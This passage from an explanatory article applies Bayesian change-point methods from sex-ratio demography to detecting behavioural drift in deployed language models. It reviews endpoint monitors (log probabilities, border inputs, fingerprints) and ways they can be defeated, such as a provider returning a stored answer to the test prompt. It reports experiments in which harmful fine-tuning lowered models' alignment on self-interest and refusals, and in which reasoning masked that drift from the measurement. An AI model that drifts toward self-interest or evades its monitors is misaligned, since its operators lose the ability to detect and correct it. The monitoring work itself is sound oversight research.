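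They rejected the later dates as implausible because China introduced its one-child policy in 1980 and, in India, prenatal diagnosis arrived soon after the country legalised abortion in 1971. This is sensible, but it means those historical dates can no longer serve as an independent check on the two estimates. Fixing the baseline also leaves its uncertainty out of the onset interval. China's baseline could lie between 1.044 and 1.082, and its imbalance grew by only about 0.006 a year, so an error of 0.01 in the baseline could shift the onset by nearly two years unless the fluctuation term absorbed it.

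### The prior on the onset year

Son preference can persist for centuries without affecting the sex ratio at birth, because parents who expect six children will probably have a son anyway. Parents who want only two are more likely to end up without one. Chao and colleagues therefore centred the prior for each country's onset on the year in which fertility falls to 2.9 children per woman, or on 1970 if fertility reached that level earlier. They ruled out any onset before 1970 or before fertility had fallen to six. The prior is a Student-t distribution, which has heavy tails, so strong data can move the estimated onset far from the centre. The estimated onset came when fertility was still 5.2 in India and when it had fallen to 1.0 in Hong Kong.

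The figure of 2.9 came from eight at-risk countries with good data. In each country, Chao and colleagues looked for five consecutive observations above the level expected without an imbalance and noted the fertility rate in the year before. They then took the median across the countries. The model later found an imbalance in seven of the eight, so the data from those seven helped to set the prior and then counted again as evidence.

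In 2019 they replaced the fertility prior with a flat one. In the twelve countries with a clear imbalance, the estimated onset moved by five years at most (Albania, from 1988 to 1993). It moved much further in other countries, where the ratio had not clearly risen and the prior had been determining the date. Turkey's onset moved from 1990 to some time after 2017, and Pakistan's from after 2017 to 1992.

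### The twelve detected imbalances

Chao and colleagues call the evidence strong when the probability is at least 95%. Twelve of the 29 countries meet this threshold, with Taiwan at 99.7% and the other eleven at 100% after rounding. None of the remaining 17 exceeds 64%, so any threshold between 64% and 99% would have given the same twelve.

| Country | Onset, with 95% credible interval | Width in years | Peak imbalance (extra boys per 100 girls) | Years from onset to peak |
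|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 1992 [1990; 1993] | 3 | 10.9 | 7 |
| Hong Kong | 2004 [2002; 2005] | 3 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Azerbaijan | 1991 [1988; 1993] | 5 | 10.4 | 10 |
| South Korea | 1982 [1978; 1984] | 6 | 7.2 | 8 |
| India | 1975 [1970; 1981] | 11 | 5.6 | 19 |
| Tunisia | 1982 [1976; 1989] | 13 | 3.6 | 13 |
| Vietnam | 2001 [1991; 2005] | 14 | 6.6 | 10 |
| Georgia | 1992 [1979; 1994] | 15 | 5.4 | 3 |
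| Taiwan | 1982 [1972; 1987] | 15 | 3.1 | 10 |
| China | 1980 [1972; 1988] | 16 | 11.4 | 20 |
| Montenegro | 1980 [1971; 1990] | 19 | 4.8 | 14 |
| Albania | 1988 [1973; 1997] | 24 | 5.9 | 15 |

An imbalance can be practically certain while its start date remains very uncertain. Albania and Armenia both have a 100% probability of an imbalance, but the interval for Albania's start date is eight times as wide. A steep rise generally helps more than a large one in dating the start. China's imbalance had the highest peak, but it took about twenty years to reach it, and the early years of such a slow rise are hard to distinguish from fluctuation.

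India's interval begins in 1970 because the prior allows no earlier onset. For Albania and South Korea, the posterior for the onset has several peaks, and a Markov chain can get stuck on one of them. Chao and colleagues ran 14 chains and weighted them by how well each predicted observations left out of the fit. Those weights need not match the posterior probability of each peak, so these two countries' intervals are probably less reliable than the rest.

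### Validation by left-out data

To test the model, Chao and colleagues withheld the newest fifth of the observations from the countries at risk (those collected from 2010 onward) and predicted them from the rest. If the 95% prediction intervals were accurate, 2.5% of the withheld observations should fall below them and 2.5% above. In the test, 4.6% fell below and 1.7% above. Half of the errors were smaller than 0.020, or two boys per 100 girls.

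In a harder test, the model predicted each country's ratios from 1970 onward without fitting the imbalance to that country's own later data. 1.4% of observations fell below the interval and 3.6% above it, and the median error grew to 0.027. The test was still easier than a real forecast, because the typical size and length of an imbalance came from a fit to all 29 countries, including the one being predicted.

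These results show that the model predicts ratios well. They are much weaker evidence that its onset dates are right, since nobody knows the true dates, and a model could date an imbalance several years wrong and still predict the ratios of the 2010s well. The results also don't test the model's probabilities. Testing those would require taking a group of countries to which the model had given a probability of, say, 60%, and counting how many turned out to have an imbalance.

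### Why a country with no sign of imbalance gets 63%

Of the 17 countries below the threshold, 12 have probabilities between 61.9% and 63.8%. Mali has 63.4%, with a median onset year of 2061 [2036; 2089]. Senegal has 63.0% and the same median onset year. Afghanistan has 63.3% and an onset in 2033 [2013; 2063], although its data show no imbalance.

The formula from the last section explains this. If Mali's imbalance is due to begin around 2061, its births up to now should look the same as if it never had one. The data are equally probable either way, so the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the posterior probability equals the prior.

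That prior is partly learned. The model gives each country its own probability of imbalance, but these vary around a shared average estimated from all 29 countries. The stated priors imply a probability of 50% for every country before any data, and data from the other countries raised Mali's to about 63%. The onset year, 2061, has a similar origin. It is when forecasters expect Mali's fertility to reach 2.9. The forecast shape of the imbalance also comes from other countries, and is the same for Mali, Senegal and Afghanistan, with 11 years of rise, 8 of plateau and 16 of decline.

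The probability covers both past and future imbalances, so to estimate whether one has already begun, the reader has to multiply it by the probability that the onset has passed. If Mali's interval leaves 2.5% on each side, the chance that an imbalance begins there before 2036 is 2.5% of 63.4%, or about 1.6%. Turkey's probability is only 34.9%, but its median onset is 1993, so the chance that an imbalance had begun by then is about 17%. Turkey is therefore a much stronger candidate for a past imbalance, even though its published probability is lower than Mali's. It is lower because Turkey's fertility fell long ago and the decades of fairly normal births since then are evidence against an imbalance, while Mali's data don't yet provide evidence either way.

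The 2019 version used a different measure, the highest probability in any year from 1970 to 2017 that sex selection had reduced the number of girls born. This measure isn't reliable either. Chao and colleagues gave Mali 41.0%, but in the same appendix they placed the whole 95% interval for the onset of its imbalance after 2017. Singapore's probability was 94.5%, just below the threshold. The 2019 model had no 0-or-1 indicator, so every country at risk eventually had an imbalance in the model, and even a tiny one counted. When the 2021 version added the indicator, Singapore's probability fell to 44.9%.

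The same thing can happen on an operator's dashboard. Suppose an operator monitors 20 endpoints, of which four have clearly drifted, ten clearly have not, and six are too new to have a useful record. If all 20 share one unknown rate of drift with a uniform prior, each of the six new endpoints gets a probability of (4 + 1) / (14 + 2), or 31%. This is a fair estimate for an endpoint the operator knows nothing about, but a colleague who sees it may think that something in the endpoint's behaviour caused it. Showing the Bayes factor next to the probability would prevent this, because the factor would be 1 for all six.

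The operator's earlier calculation avoided the other half of the problem because it only allowed drift to start on days within the record. An operator who also allows drift to start next month is making a forecast, and should report it separately.

### What carries over to a fleet of AI models

Pooling, which estimates Zimbabwe's baseline from both its own data and its region's, is the most useful part. An operator can estimate a new endpoint's baseline in the same way. Suppose the established endpoints have baselines that average 5% bad answers, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A beta prior with a = 24 and b = 450 describes that spread. A new endpoint gives 32 bad answers out of 400 in its first two days, or 8%. The pooled estimate of its baseline is (24 + 32) / (474 + 400), about 6.4%, and it moves towards the endpoint's own rate as more answers arrive.

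The regions in the sex-ratio model reflect ethnic differences in the normal ratio that demographers had already documented. An operator has no such documented groups and would have to guess which endpoints resemble one another, perhaps by provider or model family. Learning a shared rate of drift is also riskier with AI models. If one change to a provider's serving software shifts four endpoints on the same day, counting it as four events, when it is closer to one, would make the operator overestimate how likely all the other endpoints are to drift.

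Drift monitoring can also use a baseline period known to be clean, as long as the reason for trusting it comes from outside the score. Chao and colleagues trusted the years before 1970 because the means of sex selection were not yet widely available. An operator could use a period in which the provider guaranteed a fixed version, or could run an open-weight model on its own hardware. A month in which the score looked steady is a weaker baseline, because the model may have drifted before that month began.

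The third feature is that the direction of change is specified in advance. This keeps random falls from counting as evidence, but it also prevents the statistical model from detecting real ones. If an operator looks only for more refusals, the AI model could start answering requests it used to refuse without raising the probability of an imbalance.

Deciding in advance which cases are at risk is more dangerous for AI models than for countries. The equation for the 183 countries outside the at-risk list has no imbalance term, so the model could not detect an imbalance in them whatever their data. Cuba's ratio has varied widely, and the model treats all of that variation as fluctuation. For 57 of those countries, which have 3.2% of the world's births, Chao and colleagues had no information about risk and assumed there was none. A provider can change any endpoint, so an operator has little basis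 for exempting any of them.

National averages can also hide an imbalance in one part of a country. Pakistan's estimated probability of an imbalance is 63.0%, which is below the threshold, with a median start year of 2030. Chao, Wazir and Ombao (2022) analysed the country's provinces separately in *Levels and trends estimate of sex ratio at birth* and found that Balochistan had had an imbalance since 1980. Similarly, an operator who tracks only an overall refusal rate could miss a drift confined to one topic, such as medical questions.

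Other features of the sex-ratio model depend on facts about human births. The normal ratio stayed within a narrow range for most of history, which gives the constant baseline a biological justification that no behaviour score has. Falling fertility gives years of warning, whereas the closest thing an operator has is a provider's announcement, if there is one. The return to baseline is an assumption even for countries, since the sex-ratio model estimates that only two of the twelve imbalances, those in Hong Kong and South Korea, had ended by the time of their latest data. When a provider replaces an AI model, an operator has no particular reason to expect the old behaviour to come back. The sex-ratio model also allows each country only one imbalance, because no country has yet had a second, whereas a provider may update an endpoint every few weeks.

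Finally, demographers date these changes in hindsight. The interval for the onset in China is still 16 years wide, even with data on more than three decades of later births. That may be precise enough for a historian, but an operator has to decide what to do within days of the onset, when there are only a few counts from the drifted model.

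## Measuring a language model so that drift can be seen

Demographers already had a number to track, the ratio of boys to girls, but the operator of a language model has to choose what to measure. The operator can look for any change in what the endpoint serves, down to the rounding in its arithmetic, or for a change in a behaviour that someone cares about, such as how often the model gives bad answers.

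A test that detects changes to the endpoint very well may reveal little about behaviour. If a provider moves a model to different chips, nearly all of its internal probabilities shift slightly. A sensitive test will correctly raise an alarm, but the customer-service assistant may go on giving 8 bad answers a day, as before. Endpoint tests are cheap to run because they need only the first word or so of each answer, and nobody has to grade it.

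### Log probability tracking

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The logarithm of a token's probability is called its log probability, and some providers return the highest few with each answer. Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities when asked, between 5 and 20 per token.

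Log probabilities hold far more information than the token itself. Suppose the probability that a model opens its reply with "Hello" falls from 62% to 60%. An operator who sees only the replies would need about 9,000 from each version to have a good chance of noticing, while one who sees the log probabilities could notice after a few requests.

The difficulty is that an unchanged model does not return exactly the same log probabilities twice. They depend slightly on which other requests the server is processing at that moment and on which processor handles the request. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that each log probability fluctuated around a steady average. Their test therefore compares averages:

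1. Send "x" several times and ask for one token of output each time. Record the log probabilities.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. If a token is missing from one answer's list, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability separately for the two dates.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
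6. Pool all the answers, split them at random into two equal groups many times, and compute S for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the real one.

The random splits show how large S becomes by chance when the dates make no difference.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to see how small a change their test could detect. They took five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in all. They trained some versions further on between 1 and 512 conversations. In others, they deleted some of the weights or added random noise to them. They compared their test with two others, one that uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and another, model equality testing, that compares longer replies to 25 prompts.

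| Method | AUC, with 95% interval | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 [0.864; 0.958] | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 [0.802; 0.944] | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 [0.612; 0.731] | $146 |

The AUC is the chance that the test gives a higher value for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall scores don't show that log probability tracking is more accurate. The costs of the two methods clearly differ, by a factor of more than 2,000.

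Log probability tracking also detected smaller changes than the other two methods. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when Chauvin and colleagues had deleted only 0.1% of the weights, whereas the algebra questions reached that level at about 6% and model equality testing at 50%. All three methods were worse at detecting LoRA, a lighter form of training that adds a small set of new weights. In one of the models, a step of LoRA moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as a step of ordinary training.

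### The record on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from ten providers. Here they used an alarm rule instead of p-values. Each hour they computed S between the latest 24 answers and the 24 before those, and they reported a change when S was greater than 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The first condition prevents an endpoint that is always noisy from raising constant alarms. The second excludes small shifts, because an S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The rule would therefore probably miss many of the tiny changes that the same method detected in the laboratory.

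It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. Chauvin and colleagues had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes, and nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms.

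The record is still useful as one of the few sources for a prior. The 37 changes came from 42.8 years of observation, summed across all endpoints, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has a 4.6% chance of changing within twenty days, compared with the 1% the operator assumed in the first example. With a 4.6% prior, the twenty daily counts in that example would give a 98.8% probability of drift instead of 94.5%.

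But an operator should adjust this rate before using it. It counts large shifts in log probabilities, some of which may not affect the share of bad answers. On one Chutes endpoint, for example, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits up text. The rate also varies by provider. Fireworks had 9 suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. If OpenAI's endpoints changed at the average rate, the chance of seeing no changes in that time would be about 0.3%.

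The alarm also gives a rough date for the change, because S peaks when the boundary between the two 24-hour windows falls on the moment it happened. Chauvin and colleagues plot these dates without intervals around them.

Providers can make this kind of monitoring harder, intentionally or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there. A provider could also recognise the prompt "x" and return a stored answer, though it would risk embarrassment if someone noticed.

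### Border inputs

Most endpoints return only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to test these almost as sensitively. It relies on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of token is. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, the probability of choosing that token at temperature T is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

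As the temperature falls, smaller differences in score can determine the output. If two tokens' scores differ by 0.05 and all the others are far behind, the model chooses the leading token 51% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% of the time at a temperature of 0.01.

A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score, so the model's answer varies even at the lowest temperature. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the answers then almost never appears. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, such changes become impossible to detect with an ordinary prompt but easier and easier to detect with a border input. This holds for almost every direction in which the weights could move.

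Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to the same server noise that makes log probabilities fluctuate. To find border inputs, they send thousands of one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then sample up to five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt, or 15 tokens in total for five prompts.

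On altered versions of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best alternative that uses only text reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers for border inputs and found them on 78%. For a few of those endpoints, they had to let the model reason before it answered, which makes each check more expensive. They also monitored an earlier set of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change when the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more.

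Eight endpoints met this rule, and public records directly support one of them. According to its changelog, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. Two more of the endpoints served the same DeepSeek model at other providers. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on 23 January, so the other providers may have made a similar swap.

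Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate found using log probabilities. The border-input rule may catch smaller changes, or these endpoints may change more often. Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that monitoring continues and a website with live results is in progress, so better estimates may follow.

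An operator has to find border inputs separately for each model, because inputs that work on one model are no more likely than other prompts to work on another. The operator may also need to search again after a change.

### The Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids that search by using the same prompts for every endpoint. Its system, the Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests and keeps the first token of each reply. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the full set of embeddings is the endpoint's fingerprint.

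To compare two fingerprints, the system computes an energy distance for each prompt. If X and X′ are random replies from one fingerprint and Y and Y′ are random replies from the other, the energy distance is:

2 × E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here E‖X − Y‖ is the average distance between a reply from one fingerprint and a reply from the other. The formula subtracts the ordinary variation within each fingerprint, so the result is zero when the two distributions match. The system sums the distances over all prompts and gets a p-value using random splits, as in log probability tracking.

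The monitor takes a new fingerprint every few hours and compares it with the baseline. It combines the p-values from these comparisons into a running total of the evidence, in a way that accounts for repeated checking. When the total passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested this on models that they ran themselves. They changed the model family, the version, the serving software and the numerical precision of the weights, and the monitor detected each change on the next hourly fingerprint. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, the monitor needed 18 fingerprints to detect the change. There were no false alarms. Using the alarm to date the temperature change would have put it about 18 hours late, so the date of an alarm is a poor estimate of the onset.

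In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change in an endpoint run by the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This is stronger confirmation than log probability tracking received. The alarm was correct, but endpoint tests like this one don't show whether a model's answers have become better, worse or neither.

The monitor's results also varied widely between providers of the same model. In November 2025, it reported a change at nearly every fingerprint of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct on DeepInfra's endpoint, but none on the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. An operator using DeepInfra's endpoint could not have used these alarms to identify a single start date for drift.

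### A test for one chosen behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for changes in a particular behaviour. The auditor needs a function that scores each answer between 0 and 1 for that behaviour, such as an automatic toxicity scorer. The auditor sends the same prompts to the old and current models and compares the scores.

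The test works like a series of bets that the behaviour has shifted. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, let b be the score of the old model's answer and b′ the score of the current model's answer. The auditor multiplies the wealth by:

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

φ is a neural network that learns from the earlier prompts how the two sets of scores differ. ε is a tolerance, the size of shift that the auditor is willing to accept. If the true shift is no larger than that, the auditor can't expect to gain from any betting strategy, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The test raises an alarm when it does. If each prompt multiplied the wealth by 1.01, the alarm would come after about 300 prompts.

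If the auditor treated a wealth of 20 as a Bayes factor and started with a prior of 1%, the posterior probability of a shift would be 17%, so a wealth of 20 does not mean that a shift is 95% probable.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning them and kept ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change even in the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. When they compared each original model with itself, the test gave a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

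They also trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks that had nothing to do with toxicity. All five resulting models became more toxic on average. The most toxic one, whose tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was even more toxic than a version of Llama 3 deliberately trained to refuse less. The test flagged all five models every time at the strictest tolerances, but almost none at the loosest.

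The tolerance is hard to choose because it is not in a familiar unit such as the percentage of toxic answers. Richter and colleagues based it on differences an auditor would accept. For translation, they measured how much Llama 3's scores shifted when the prompt included worked examples, and used that shift as the tolerance. The test then separated Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly every run, after only 100 prompts.

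The test needs answers from the old model, which may be unavailable once the provider replaces it, so an operator should store answers beforehand. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to detect isolated changes, such as a backdoor that affects only rare prompts.

### Kaplan's instrument

The behavioural shift test can show that toxicity has changed by more than a given tolerance, but not by how many percentage points. Kaplan measures both the size of a drift and the smallest drift the measurement could have detected.

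The instrument consists of sets of questions, and each set measures one disposition. The self-interest set, for example, has 30 questions about whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task needs, with six paraphrases of each. A similar set tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Another has 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model classifies each answer as aligned or not.

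Kaplan uses a null test to measure how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. Each of 40 model set-ups answered the questions twice. The two self-interest readings typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the variation came from the models' randomness and little from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would.

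The smallest detectable drift is the change that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. On the self-interest questions, it was about 3 points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models that started with a lower rate. For harmful requests it was between 11 and 23 points, because that set has only 35 questions and no paraphrases. An operator needs four times as many questions to halve the smallest detectable drift.

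The same formula applies to the operator's 200 daily prompts. With a known baseline of 4% bad answers, one day's standard error is about 1.4 points, so a rise of about 4 points can be detected in a single day. Detecting the rise from 4% to 7% would take about two days. Detecting changes in rarer behaviours takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that detecting the imagined rise in misalignment from 0.4% to 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

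### Known doses of harmful training

Kaplan deliberately caused drift in two models and found that reasoning can hide it. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan trained versions of each model on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The table shows how far the share of aligned answers on self-interest moved, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

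| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning off, the drift was already 30 points when the harmful share was 75%, but with reasoning on it did not show until the share reached 90%. At 75%, the model gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and 2% with it on.

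A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though the model had usually not finished by then. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler may also have hidden some of the drift, but that result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to influence the answer again. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

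If an operator records the behaviour score with reasoning on, a low probability of drift applies only to that setting. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and with it off.

An overall score can also hide drift, just as Pakistan's average hid Balochistan's imbalance. In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven dispositions into one score. Fully harmful training moved that score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, although self-interest alone had fallen by about 18 points.

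The experiment also gives the best evidence for separating endpoint changes from behaviour changes. Kaplan read Qwen's internal activations along a direction associated with power-seeking. Training on correct advice shifted this reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful answers, yet the model trained on correct advice did not become less aligned on self-interest. A log probability test would probably have raised an alarm for both versions without showing which one gave dangerous advice.

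However, with reasoning off, the Qwen version trained on correct advice had a refusal rate for harmful requests 31 points lower than the unmodified model's. An operator who tracked only the model's self-interest would have missed this drop.

Kaplan tested two small open models and no provider updates, so the results don't show how often this kind of drift happens on commercial endpoints. It is also unknown whether reasoning hides drift as completely in larger models.

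### ChatGPT-5, tested twice

Kirgis and colleagues found a large reversal in ChatGPT-5's behaviour on a commercial endpoint between August and October 2025. It appeared in 20-turn conversations, in which an AI grader scored every reply for four kinds of positive and four kinds of negative behaviour.

Kaplan notes that OpenAI can point the endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, at a newer version at any time. So a change isn't surprising, though its size is striking.

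Two tests cannot date the change, because every onset between them predicts the same data and so has the same likelihood ratio in the change-point formula. The posterior over those dates is therefore identical to the prior. With a flat prior over the seven weeks, the 95% credible interval would cover about 47 of the 49 days. Even a short test every week would have narrowed the interval to about a week.

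Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the chat application, where research assistants had to copy each message by hand. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the application, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in the application. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI's documentation nevertheless presents the API endpoints as a way to test the behaviour of its chat models. An auditor who tracks the API every day could accurately date the start of a change that the application's users never experienced.

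### From alarms to a probability of drift

None of these studies computes a probability of drift. The table lists what each one reports.

| Study or method | What it reports | What it shows about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking, in the laboratory | A p-value | Nothing |
| Log probability tracking, on live endpoints | An alarm | An approximate date, with no interval |
| Border inputs | An alarm | The day the answers moved away from the reference, with no interval |
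| Stability Monitor | p-values, combined into an alarm | The date of the alarm, which can be late |
| Behavioural shift test | An alarm | Nothing |
| Kaplan's instrument | The size of the drift, with an interval | Nothing |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two average levels | Only that the change came between the two tests |

A limited search found no study that applies Bayesian change-point estimation to the records of a deployed language model, though one may exist. Xie proposes change-point alarms for such models, with the alarm defined as the first time a detection statistic exceeds a threshold. The proposal includes no data and no posterior.

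*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) is the closest application to language models, and it looks for change points within a single reply. For each token, the paper estimates which final outcomes are likely from that point on and measures how far these have moved from the outcomes that were likely at the start. A Bayesian model then estimates the probability that a change occurred at each token, and a comparison with a no-change model tests whether any change occurred. An operator wants the same two estimates, but over dates instead of positions in a text.

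The monitoring methods already collect most of the data that the calculation needs. Suppose an operator has five border inputs, which are prompts on which the unchanged model gives two tokens equally often. After a change, one of the two tokens appears 98% of the time on each prompt. The operator draws three answers per prompt each day. The unchanged model gives three identical answers on a given prompt one day in four, and on all five prompts about one day in 1,000. The changed model gives three identical answers on all five prompts on 74% of days.

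If it happens, the Bayes factor is therefore about 760. At 0.86 changes a year, the prior probability that an endpoint changes on a given day is about 0.24%, and the Bayes factor raises this to about 64%. If all five prompts give the same tokens again the next day, the combined Bayes factor is about 18 million and the posterior rises above 99.99%. These figures assume that every answer is an independent draw, which may not be true of requests that reach the same server at the same moment.

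The result would be the probability that the endpoint had changed. The operator would still need the 200 graded prompts to find out whether the assistant had begun to give more bad answers, but can use the two records together. In the ten-day example, the operator put half of the prior on one date because of a provider's announcement. An endpoint alarm can be a reason to do the same when the provider has announced nothing.

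## When a probability of drift justifies an alarm

An operator who has computed a probability of drift still has to decide whether to call an engineer. The decision depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a late one, and on how much of the probability came from the prior.

In the ten-day example, a prior of 1% gave a posterior of 99.3%. The table shows the posteriors for other priors, using each of the three Bayes factors that the same counts produced under different assumptions about the rates of bad answers.

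| Prior probability of drift | Both rates known (Bayes factor 13,470) | Rates known roughly (500) | Neither rate known (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.1% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 84% | 2% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 98% | 18% |

If the operator knows both rates, a hundredfold difference in the prior changes the posterior by less than seven percentage points. With a Bayes factor of 500, the same difference moves the posterior from 33% to 98%, so two operators with the same counts could reasonably make opposite decisions. Reporting the Bayes factor would have revealed the prior behind Mali's 63%, and it also lets readers apply their own priors.

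### Where a prior could come from

The best available source for the prior probability of drift is a count of past changes. At the average rate in the log-probability record, an endpoint has a 0.24% chance of changing on any given day, but rates differed widely between providers, and OpenAI's endpoints had no suspected changes. OpenAI's rate should still be set above zero, because otherwise no evidence could raise the probability of drift.

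One compromise is to assume that providers' yearly rates of change follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.86, the average in that record. The estimated rate for a provider with c changes in t endpoint-years is then (c + 1) / (t + 1.16), where 1.16 is 1 divided by 0.86. Fireworks had nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, which gives 1.9 changes a year, or a daily chance of 0.52%. OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, which gives 0.12 changes a year, or a daily chance of 0.034%.

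In *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, Deng, Lu and Chen (2016) favour a similar approach for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. They would learn the prior from the company's past tests, assuming the new test is as likely to succeed as the old ones were. That assumption is less reliable for AI models, because a provider can change how often it updates them.

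### Lindley's paradox

The operator also needs a prior for the size of the drift, and more data will not correct a bad choice. Suppose the baseline is exactly 5%. After an announced update, the operator grades 4,000 answers and finds 240 bad ones, or 6%. If nothing had changed, a count at least this high would occur about one time in 400. But if the operator's prior for the drifted rate is uniform from 0 to 100%, the count is twice as probable without drift as with it. If the prior is instead uniform from 5% to 10%, the same count is 10 times as probable with drift as without it.

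Statisticians call this conflict between the p-value and the Bayes factor Lindley's paradox, after a 1957 paper by Dennis Lindley. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives the general pattern. When the prior is wide, the Bayes factor in favour of no change is proportional to:

(τ / σ) × exp(−z² / 2)

Here σ is the standard error of the measured rate, z is the number of standard errors between that rate and the baseline, and τ is the width of the prior on the drifted rate. A prior 20 times as wide therefore makes the evidence for no change 20 times as strong. Lindley's paper had left out the width, and Bartlett pointed this out the same year.

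Collecting more answers makes σ smaller, so a given z is weaker evidence of drift. A rise to 5.1% over 400,000 answers is about as improbable by chance as the rise to 6% over 4,000, yet under the uniform prior it favours no drift by about 17 to 1. In most estimation problems the prior matters less as data accumulate, and Cousins notes that people used to those problems are surprised that the result here still depends on it.

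Statisticians have not agreed on a remedy. Particle physicists mostly report p-values and require a departure of five standard errors before announcing a discovery. They often have good reason to think their null hypothesis is almost exactly true, but operators rarely do. With 400,000 answers the standard error is 0.03 percentage points, and few operators know a baseline that precisely. Operators are therefore left with the earlier advice to set a realistic range for the drifted rate in advance.

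### Updating the probability every morning

The calculation so far uses a finished record, but a monitor has to decide every day, with no end date, whether to raise an alarm. Xie argues that deployed language models need statistics built for this situation. People query the same system repeatedly, adapt their prompts to its earlier replies and use its outputs selectively, so a guarantee that holds for one test on independent prompts may fail over a long series of such queries. Xie would monitor the system much as a factory monitors a production line, with alarms that trigger recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature.

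This is a good case for sequential monitoring. However, Xie stresses that interactions depend on each other, and this dependence also weakens many standard alarm rules, which assume independent observations. An operator can reduce the dependence by sending fixed prompts in fresh sessions.

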